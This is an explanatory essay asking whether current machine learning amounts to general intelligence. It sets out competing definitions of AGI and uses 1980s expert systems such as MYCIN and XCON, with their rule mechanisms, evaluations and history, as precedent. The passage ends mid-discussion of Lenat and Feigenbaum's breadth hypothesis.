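# Is Today's Machine Learning General Intelligence? The Arguments and the Precedent of Expert Systems

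## What do general intelligence, expert systems and machine learning mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that can handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, at about the human level or above. A narrow system performs well only in the domain its makers designed it for. Researchers disagree about whether machine learning, the method behind almost all current AI, has produced general intelligence or ever could.

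Sceptics hold that machine learning is a kind of regression, a statistical technique for fitting a formula to data, and that fitting a formula is not thinking. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl describing current approaches as "just fitting a curve to data". The science fiction writer Ted Chiang would have preferred the name "applied statistics" to "artificial intelligence". In the 1980s companies and governments invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts to reach conclusions in one specialist field, and then the market collapsed. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* draws lessons from that boom and bust for the present enthusiasm for language models. Pearl's complaint is about how the systems work, while Senator's comparison is about how research rises and falls with commercial booms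 and busts, so a person could easily accept one and not the other.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a team of four from philosophy, linguistics and computer science, take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They look at what current systems can do and conclude that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

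### Written rules and fitted functions

To build a spam filter in the older style, a programmer asks someone who knows about junk mail how to recognize it, and writes the answer down as rules. One rule might mark a message as spam if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. An expert system has many such rules and a separate component, the inference engine, that works out which of them apply to each case.

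The machine-learning version starts from old messages that people have already labelled as spam or not spam. The programmer picks a function with adjustable numbers, say one for each word, and writes no rule about prizes. The filter adds up the numbers for the words in a message and classifies it as spam if the total is above zero. At first the numbers are arbitrary and the filter is useless. A training procedure then repeatedly compares the filter's outputs with the labels and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the mismatch, until "prize" stands at perhaps +2.1 and "agenda" at −1.4. This is regression in the broad sense that matters for this dispute, which means choosing a function's parameters so that its outputs match known data as closely as possible. Critics call it "curve fitting", which suggests that the function captures patterns without understanding anything.

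If spammers start writing "pr1ze", both filters let the message through, because the written rule no longer matches and the fitted function has no number for the new spelling. To fix the rule-based filter, someone has to spot the trick and write another rule, whereas the fitted one needs only fresh labelled messages and another round of training. But fitted functions can be harder to interpret than rules. Anyone can still read the numbers for a few dozen words, but large models spread what they have learned over enormous quantities of numbers. According to Communications of the ACM, these have "no documented correspondence to specific pieces of knowledge", so people cannot trace the reasons for an answer as they can with a chain of rules.

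### Neural networks, language models and reinforcement learning

A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, built from many small, nearly identical parts. These parts are called "neurons", though they only loosely resemble those in a brain. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number that depends on the total. The neurons form layers, and each layer feeds the next. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network built in hardware in the late 1950s, connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights.

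Rosenblatt's machine had only one layer of weights, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how severely that restricts the patterns such a device can recognise. Extra layers remove this restriction, but when thousands of weights in several layers contribute to a wrong output, it is hard to tell which ones to change and by how much. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated a solution called back-propagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Deep learning means training networks with many layers in this way.

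A large language model is a neural network whose first training task is to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a sentence, it returns a probability for each possible continuation. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nobody has to label the training text, because the next word is already the right answer. IBM's speech researchers were already estimating the chances of one word following another in the 1970s, with much simpler models, according to Communications of the ACM. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes that today's language models contain none of the hand-made grammar parsers or logical forms that dominated AI in the late twentieth century.

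Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model on other goals, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and changes so as to score higher. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a coin game. The player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which comes up half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps track of the results will shift towards guessing zero or two. Unlike the learner in the spam example, which was given the correct label for every message, a reinforcement learner receives only a reward indicating how good its situation is, and has to find out which actions lead to more reward.

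### Four definitions of general intelligence

In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence, and each gave a somewhat different answer. AI researchers have not agreed on a definition either. Most would accept that general intelligence involves handling many kinds of task, including new ones, but they disagree about what to measure.

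Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The test is broad because the questions can touch on almost any human subject. Turing's examples include a sonnet about the Forth Bridge and a chess endgame, so a program that could only play chess would fail as soon as the topic changed. Another example asks for the sum of two five-digit numbers, and the answer Turing supplies is off by 100. He later remarks that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

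Turing's imitation game is weak as a definition because it rewards passing for human, which is not obviously the same as being intelligent. Turing conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person and lose, but he argued that this objection doesn't matter if a machine can win. Chen and colleagues keep the game's breadth but don't require a machine to pass for human. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, they ask for ability across several domains (mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning, creative work) and strong performance within them, but not perfection or a human-like design.

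Legg and Hutter also want breadth, without a human judge or human subject matter. They boil dozens of earlier definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent being tested is π, defined formally as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action. An environment, μ, is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action, such as the coin game or chess. The set E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) measures success as the agent's expected total reward in that environment.

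The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight given to each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted successes.

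The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial produces the same four numbers and then 58. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is a narrow system. It gets a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so the weighting ranks it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

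Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every case, and Legg and Veness (2011) admit in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure description length. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection holds, intelligence could still be measured across many environments, but not with the weights Υ uses.

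In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) challenges a more basic assumption, that skill shows intelligence at all. Developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. When a person plays chess well, we infer general intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that would be useful elsewhere. We can't infer the same of a program that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its initial knowledge, the amount of practice it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

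On this view, skill is the output of intelligence. Chollet's formal version separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In his example, the procedure that trains a game-playing network is the intelligent system, and the finished network, frozen after training, is only a skill program. He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, to measure learning rather than stored knowledge. The puzzles assume no knowledge of language, only what infants seem to be born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

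Legg and Hutter are closer to this view than they first appear, because an agent that learns quickly from experience collects more reward and so also scores higher on their measure. But they give full credit for knowledge that the agent's makers built in, which Chollet wants to subtract. He also rejects their single scale for all possible minds. Human intelligence is itself specialised (people pack shapes well in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four), and he thinks it is the only sensible reference point for now. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that tests based on his approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

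In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *The Rise and Fall of $G$ in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the research on human intelligence testing. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they derive ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent signifies AGI. Strength in one ability therefore cannot make up for weakness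 in another, and a system that was perfect in everything except storing new memories would score 90 per cent.

The list deliberately leaves out physical skills and economic usefulness. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AGI, both co-wrote the definition, so it at least does not come from only one side of the debate. However, Legg and Hutter had argued years earlier that tests made for people assume the test-taker is not just a collection of special tricks for answering test questions, which a computer might be. Hendrycks and colleagues try to limit this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately and by specifying kinds of task rather than one fixed set of questions that developers could train on.

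### Behaviour and inner process

Three of these definitions judge a system by what it does. Chollet's judges it by how efficiently it learns. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes this kind of definition as a move from outcomes to process, much as teachers call a student gifted for learning quickly rather than for knowing a lot. Chollet still tests a machine by setting it tasks, controlling for what it had to start with, and does not look inside it for understanding.

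On a stricter view, the test of intelligence is the inner process. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that he would not put a machine on a level with a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that nobody can inspect another person's feelings either, so if we applied Jefferson's standard to people, each of us could be sure only of our own mind. He added that examiners use oral questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot fashion. Turing treated sustained good answers as evidence about the process behind them.

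The philosopher Ned Block attacked that step. He imagined a machine that holds a table of questions and ready-made answers, large enough to get through any conversation in Turing's game. It behaves intelligently, but most people feel it has no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter accept that the same argument applies to their own measure, but say they do not care whether something succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurd table, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. Unlike them, Chollet can deny that the table is intelligent, because it has learned nothing and its makers supplied all of its skill in advance. No one could build such a table, so the example proves only that a machine could in principle behave intelligently without an intelligent process behind it, not that any existing system does.

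The charge that machine learning is "only regression" can therefore mean two things. It may be a prediction about behaviour, that a fitted function will fail on tasks unlike its training data (out-of-distribution tasks) and so will never be general. Experiments can support or refute that prediction. Or it may be a claim about process, that fitting is not thinking however well the system performs. No test result could settle that claim, and anyone who accepts Legg and Hutter's standard has no reason to count it as an objection. Chen and colleagues argue from behaviour, so their case answers the prediction but not the claim about process.

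### A short timeline

Writing rules and training networks are about equally old approaches to AI. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* traces their rivalry to the years around a single summer workshop.

- 1956: Researchers meet for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College in the United States. John McCarthy's proposal for the meeting introduces the term "artificial intelligence".
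- Late 1960s: The first expert systems appear.
- Early 1980s: Expert systems attract investors and public money, and AI moves out of the laboratory into start-ups and large companies.
- 1986: Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams publish their paper on back-propagation. Attendance at AI conferences peaks in the same year.
- Late 1980s: The market for expert systems crashes and an AI winter begins, a period in which funding and interest fall sharply. Conference attendance keeps falling until about 1999.
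- 2012: AlexNet, a deep neural network that Alex Krizhevsky wrote in Hinton's laboratory, wins the ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Within a year almost every entrant uses neural networks.
- 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and, as Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* notes, "artificial intelligence" soon comes to mean, in everyday talk, systems that generate text and images.

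## How did expert systems work, and how well did they perform?

An expert system stores its knowledge of a subject separately from the code that applies it. An ordinary payroll program also contains a good deal of knowledge about tax, but its programmers have built that knowledge into the steps of one calculation. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) point out in *Expert Systems* that programmers would have to recode such a program before it could give tax advice, such as how two more deductions would change the bill. If the tax rules were stored in a separate list, programmers could use the same list for both payroll and tax advice.

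The approach grew out of DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of unknown molecules from laboratory measurements such as mass spectra. It generated candidate structures and tested them against the data. Its developers wrote much of the chemistry directly into the program's procedures, which was practical because the knowledge needed to read a spectrum changes slowly. *Expert systems* (Shadbolt, 1989) reports that many people consider another Stanford program, MYCIN, the first expert system. MYCIN advised doctors on treating infections and kept its medical knowledge in explicit rules.

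### Rules, facts and the inference engine

Each rule has an "if" part, which lists conditions, and a "then" part, which gives a conclusion or an action. The program also keeps a store of facts about the current case. It starts with almost none and adds more as the user answers questions and as rules produce conclusions. Many systems also have an explanation facility, which shows the user the rules behind a question or a conclusion.

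The inference engine can work through the rules in two directions. Suppose there are two rules about heating: if the pilot light is out, the boiler is cold, and if the boiler is cold, the radiators are cold. In forward chaining, the engine starts from the facts. Given that the pilot light is out, it adds "the boiler is cold" to the store, which makes the second rule apply, so it adds "the radiators are cold". In backward chaining, it starts from a question, such as whether the radiators are cold. It looks for a rule that could answer the question and finds one that depends on whether the boiler is cold. The rule for the boiler depends on the pilot light, so the engine asks the user about that. Backward chaining suits diagnosis, where a doctor could order any number of tests but only a few are relevant. Forward chaining suits jobs in which most of the facts are available at the start and the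 program has to build something from them.

Because MYCIN's rules were separate from its engine, developers could remove the medical knowledge and keep the rest, which they named EMYCIN, for "essential MYCIN". It consisted of a language for writing rules, a backward-chaining engine, a method for handling uncertainty and the explanation facility. Anyone with a diagnostic problem could add new rules to it. Such products, called shells, soon spread to personal computers. Shadbolt quotes the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who in 1987 was surprised by how many commercially interesting problems such a simple mechanism could solve. Bundy's typical example was a system of fewer than 100 rules that diagnosed faults in one specialised piece of equipment.

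### How experts' knowledge became rules

The job of getting the rules out of the experts fell to knowledge engineers, whose title was still new in 1980. One of them, John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, built R1, a program that worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from Digital Equipment Corporation, and wrote an unusually frank account of its development.

McDermott began with five or six days of tuition at Digital and two thick manuals. From these he wrote a prototype that could handle simple orders. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how he then spent four months showing the program's output to people who did the job for a living. When an expert objected to something, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked what was wrong with its conditions. He either changed the rule or split it in two so that the program would distinguish two situations it had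 previously treated alike. Then he ran more orders and went back to the experts.

The cycle of test case and correction was necessary because the experts could not recite everything they knew. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, but they had not. McDermott concluded in *The Formative Years* (1981) that experts see what knowledge is missing only when the program makes a mistake. The prototype had about 250 rules and the version that Digital later tested had about 750, so the special cases took about twice as many rules as the basic job.

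MYCIN's developers worked in much the same way, running cases through the program and revising its rules whenever they found a problem. By 1973 they had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacterial blood infection, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a retrospective account of MYCIN's testing.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

A doctor treating a serious infection often has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN's task was to decide which organisms were causing significant disease, estimate their identities, and pick drugs that would cover the likely ones without harming the patient. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) explains how the program worked. MYCIN started with 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978.

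Rule 037, a typical example, applies when the organism's identity is not yet certain and laboratory work shows that it is gram-negative (it fails to hold a particular dye), rod-shaped and able to grow in air. Its conclusion is that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the class of the organism is enterobacteriaceae", a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN worked backward from a goal rather than forward from laboratory findings. Every consultation began with rule 092, which recommended treatment if some organism required it. The engine then looked up the rules for deciding whether an organism required treatment. One of these, rule 090, linked the need for treatment to whether the organism was associated with significant disease. MYCIN had five rules for judging significance. One of them, rule 038, concluded that an organism was probably significant if it came from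 a part of the body that is normally sterile. No rule could determine where the sample came from, so the program prompted the doctor for that information.

MYCIN therefore asked a question only when a rule needed the answer, and if an early condition in a rule failed, it did not ask about the rest. It asked the doctor for laboratory results and used rules only if the doctor did not know, but for matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first. The order of questions could seem arbitrary, and doctors were annoyed when the basic ones did not come at the beginning, so Shortliffe made an exception and put those first. Many questions were yes-or-no because the program could not reliably recognise that "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin" means meningitis.

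For each fact it might need to establish, the program kept a list of the rules that could help establish it. The rules did not refer to one another by number. A new rule went onto the appropriate list and was available from the next consultation, without anyone redrawing a diagram of how the rules fitted together.

### Combining uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (known to be true) that the expert supplied with the rule. Facts about the patient had certainty factors too. Suppose the dye result is certain (1.0), the rod shape is fairly likely (0.8) and growth in air is less clear (0.6). MYCIN would take the lowest of these, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions held, and multiply it by the rule's 0.8. It would then add the conclusion about the family of bacteria to its store of facts with a certainty of 0.48. If the certainty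 of any condition had been 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have treated that condition as false and ignored the rule.

Often several rules supported the same conclusion. If one gave it a certainty of *a* and another gave it *b*, with both positive, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

If one rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.8 and another supports it with 0.5, the combined certainty is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The first rule leaves the total 0.2 short of full certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result (0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9), and no amount of suggestive evidence can push the total past 1.

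Shortliffe did not intend these numbers as probabilities, though they look like them. He had doctors enter their confidence as a whole number between −10 and 10, partly to discourage the comparison. The formula also counts a clue twice if two rules rest on it, so experts had to watch for this overlap when writing rules.

### What the explanations explained

Whenever the program asked a question, the doctor could type RULE to see the rule it was trying to apply, written in stilted English. Typing WHY let the doctor trace the whole chain of reasoning back to the original goal. The program built the English from templates attached to each element of a rule, so the text corresponded exactly to the rule it was using.

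But a doctor who kept asking MYCIN for reasons would eventually get no further answer. Bobrow and colleagues call MYCIN a "shallow" system because it associated symptoms with diseases but had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. MYCIN could display Rule 037, but it could not explain why gram-negative rods that grow in air tend to belong to that family, because the experts' reasons for the rule were not in the program.

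### The blinded evaluation of 1979

MYCIN's developers first evaluated it by asking specialists to judge its advice. In two studies on blood infections, each with 15 cases, the specialists approved of about 75% of the advice. This seemed low for an expert, but the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and there were signs that they held it to a stricter standard than a human colleague. Also, no one knew what score a human specialist would get.

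*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems by hiding MYCIN's prescriptions among those of people. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked deliberately chose ten difficult and varied past cases of meningitis from a county hospital, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous forms. The researchers ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The eight could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

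Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on managing meningitis, then judged the ten prescriptions for each case. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a uniform format, and did not know that one came from a program. Each specialist first wrote down their own recommendation, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Across the ten cases, they made 800 ratings. The table counts both "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" as acceptable.

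| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable, out of 80 | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
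| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%, compared with a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The specialists' scores also make the earlier 75% look better, since experts evidently reject much of one another's advice.

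Like MYCIN, the hospital's own doctors never missed a treatable organism, but this was partly because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. In the three cases where it failed to get approval from most of the evaluators, it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many of them wanted a combination of two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism.

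Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to thoroughness. A rare disease, once in the rules, is never forgotten. Five of the seven organisms missed in the study came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. A week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before the patient reaches hospital is a subtle clue to tuberculosis, and MYCIN checked for such clues systematically.

Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases, ten, as their study's main limitation. They explain that evaluators could not reasonably have been asked to work through many more, and add that MYCIN had done well in less formal tests on several hundred other cases. The results are good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as the faculty specialists did, but they do not show that it was better. It led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the statistically significant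 difference in the study was among all ten prescribers taken together. It remained unknown whether doctors would use MYCIN, and whether patients would do better if they did.

### R1 at Digital Equipment

R1 checked that each customer's order for a Digital computer was complete, then decided which board went into which slot, in which cabinet, with which cables. Digital let customers choose from a long list of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical machine in the VAX-11/780 line had about 90 components, chosen from 420. Before R1, Digital had tried three times to automate the task with conventional programs and failed.

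The program, which Digital renamed XCON, used forward chaining. It read the order, looked up a description of each component, and repeatedly searched for rules whose conditions fitted the current state of the design. One rule applied when a disk drive with two ports had not yet been assigned and two suitable controllers were free, and it connected the drive to both. That changed the design, which made other rules apply, and the process repeated until the machine was fully configured. If several rules fitted at once, the program applied the one with the most specific conditions.

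McDermott had expected R1 to propose arrangements and then test them, much as DENDRAL did, but to his surprise it rarely needed to. With enough rules, it could almost always pick a correct next step, which it never had to undo. The one exception was ordering the modules along a certain data connection, where it sometimes had to try a few alternatives. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computer time.

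In the autumn of 1979 Digital gave R1 fifty recent orders to configure. Six experts checked the output, spending an hour or more on nearly every order. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten involved finer details than human configurers usually worked out. Digital began using the program in January 1980, expecting it to soon get at least 90% of orders right.

R1 did not work well in the factories at first. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott divides the reports into five roughly equal classes, two of which were not the program's fault because they came from data entry mistakes or from misunderstandings by the person reporting. The other three suggest that perhaps a quarter of all orders exposed errors in R1's rules or its descriptions of components. The fifty orders used to test R1 had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible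 ones. R1 also drew a complaint for adding necessary parts that were missing from an order. Its designers had intended this, but the factory's practice was to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

XCON's performance improved as Digital's staff corrected its rules and added more. Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 it configured over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems, faster and more accurately than before. By then it had about 3,500 rules. A teaching page from Middlesex University gives its accuracy as 95–98% over 80,000 orders by the same year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of the rules changed every year, so rewriting them was a permanent job.

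Estimates of how much XCON saved Digital vary. In the late 1980s, Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported $25 million a year, and Middlesex University gives the same figure for 1986. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a web article written for a general audience, gives $40 million for 1986, but that figure has no clear primary source. The $25 million figure is safer to quote, though neither Time nor Middlesex explains how it was calculated. It is easy to believe the savings were real, because Digital's customers paid once their machines were working, so every order that arrived with a part missing delayed payment.

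### Ability outside the domain

All ten patients in the 1979 study had meningitis, and Digital's fifty test orders came from the VAX line. The test results therefore give no direct evidence of what the programs could do elsewhere, but the programs' design does. In 1975 MYCIN could take account of 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or the patient's allergies, and no other fact about a patient could affect its advice. Shortliffe himself thought it "a dubious assumption" that these covered everything clinically relevant. Bobrow and colleagues add that the rules in such systems often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained, so a program could apply them to a case they did not fit without warning the user.

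R1's early treatment of floor space illustrates what was missing. The program treated the customer's computer room as indefinitely long and set out all the cabinets in a straight line, so it could not work out the lengths of some of the cables. A new employee at Digital would have known without being told that a room has limited space. Correcting this in R1 took about 100 extra rules and three months of work by two people at Carnegie Mellon.

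Expert systems could be extended to new problems, sometimes quite easily. Two Digital employees adapted R1 to another VAX model, the 11/750, and many of the existing rules still applied. MYCIN was extended from blood infections to meningitis, and EMYCIN reused its engine outside medicine. But each time, people had to work out what the new problem required and write the rules. McDermott mentions in passing "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, as Chollet proposes, the intelligence in these projects belonged to the experts and knowledge engineers rather than to the programs they produced.

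Some researchers were already trying to build systems with deeper knowledge. SOPHIE, for example, reasoned from first principles about how physical devices work, and could use the same knowledge to predict a device's behaviour and to suggest which part had broken. Bobrow and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of such work as a system general enough to span domains and apply common sense. They report that in 1986 systems with this deeper knowledge were usually too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them.

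## Did their builders expect expert systems to lead to general intelligence?

The makers of expert systems mostly did not sell them as the road to artificial intelligence, according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), though people who cite these systems as a warning often say they did. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and traced many old forecasts to their original sources to help a grant-maker, the Open Philanthropy Project, decide how seriously to take predictions of human-level AI. Hype about human-level machines seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973. He concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about commercially useful programs for narrow jobs, though he called the evidence mixed.

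Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who recalled that the field moved from general problem-solvers to expert programs in the 1970s partly because general intelligence looked too hard. Companies wanted the programs because they saved money. By about 1988 the chemicals firm DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, with estimated savings of $10 million a year.

Even the business press was fairly careful. A 1982 Fortune article opened by asking whether AI was close to a breakthrough and compared genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to get even simple, narrow programs to work. Two years later, the same writer wrote in Fortune that expert systems could not learn and had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

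At a conference panel in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott warned that expectations of AI might be too high and could end in disaster. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh, quotes his worst case: self-driving vehicles would fail to work, Japan's government would abandon its computing project, start-ups would fail and large companies would lose interest. These are disappointments about products and funding rather than about human-level machines, so they fit Muehlhauser's reading.

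Muehlhauser's count of published forecasts is weaker evidence. He used a collection of 65 predictions of human-level AI. Only three date from 1971 to 1992, and all three were extrapolations from growth in computing power. He warns that the collection may be heavily biased towards forecasts that were easy to find. It also seems to omit a 1987 forecast by Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat, two of the most prominent people in the field.

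### The knowledge principle

Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, helped build DENDRAL, the chemistry program from which expert systems grew. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he described the first generation of AI researchers as convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that studying chess could reveal them. His experience with DENDRAL suggested otherwise. The program's reasoning was simple, and it worked because it contained a lot of chemical knowledge.

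Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, generalized this into the knowledge principle, which holds that a system performs a difficult task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". Their example was DENDRAL working out the structure of a molecule with the formula C20H43N. Each kind of knowledge they gave the program left it with fewer structures to consider.

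| Knowledge added | Candidate structures remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each kind of atom can form) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, it no longer matters how cleverly the program searches. Lenat and Feigenbaum calculated that getting the same speed-up from hardware would take about 43 million processors. The table also shows that some kinds of knowledge helped far more than others. The first principles of chemistry eliminated only about a sixth of the remaining candidates, while the resonance rules eliminated all but one.

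They estimated that a system could do many useful jobs competently with only 50 to 1,000 rules, and would need about as many again to cover most of the rare cases. R1, with about 750 rules, roughly fits this estimate. Haigh reports that Feigenbaum still insists that a system with a few hundred carefully chosen rules can match the decisions of a highly capable professional. His claim concerns expert-level performance in one field, and MYCIN's results on meningitis had already given it some support.

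Lenat and Feigenbaum also made a much bolder claim, the "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis. It held that the bottleneck was knowledge. In their view, deduction, induction and analogy were already understood well enough, and intelligent behaviour required no undiscovered, sophisticated reasoning method. If that was right, builders could turn an expert system into a general intelligence just by adding knowledge, though perhaps an enormous amount. DENDRAL's success could not establish this, because a program that needs only simple reasoning in chemistry might need a quite different kind in other fields.

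### The Fifth Generation project

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project. A standard AI textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, summarises it as a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". That phrase is vague, but Haigh describes a more specific aim, which was to make computers suit people better, partly by letting them use ordinary language. Neither account mentions a promise of human-level general intelligence.

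Feigenbaum led a campaign to persuade Americans that the project was a major economic threat. He argued that Japan had already overtaken the United States in televisions and motorcycles, and would do the same in computing unless the US government invested massively in expert systems. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". His argument was about industrial leadership and didn't depend on the machines having general intelligence.

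The campaign was very successful. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to meet the Japanese challenge. Britain launched the Alvey programme, and Europe launched ESPRIT. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. It promised Congress direct military uses and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. According to Haigh, DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. That assumption was very optimistic, but a self-driving vehicle would still be a narrow system.

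### The breadth hypothesis

By 1987 Feigenbaum was making more ambitious claims, but not about the expert systems of the time. He and Lenat called those "just a local maximum", like the top of a hill with higher ground beyond it. To progress further, AI would have to overcome brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail suddenly on cases its rules don't cover. As an example, they imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

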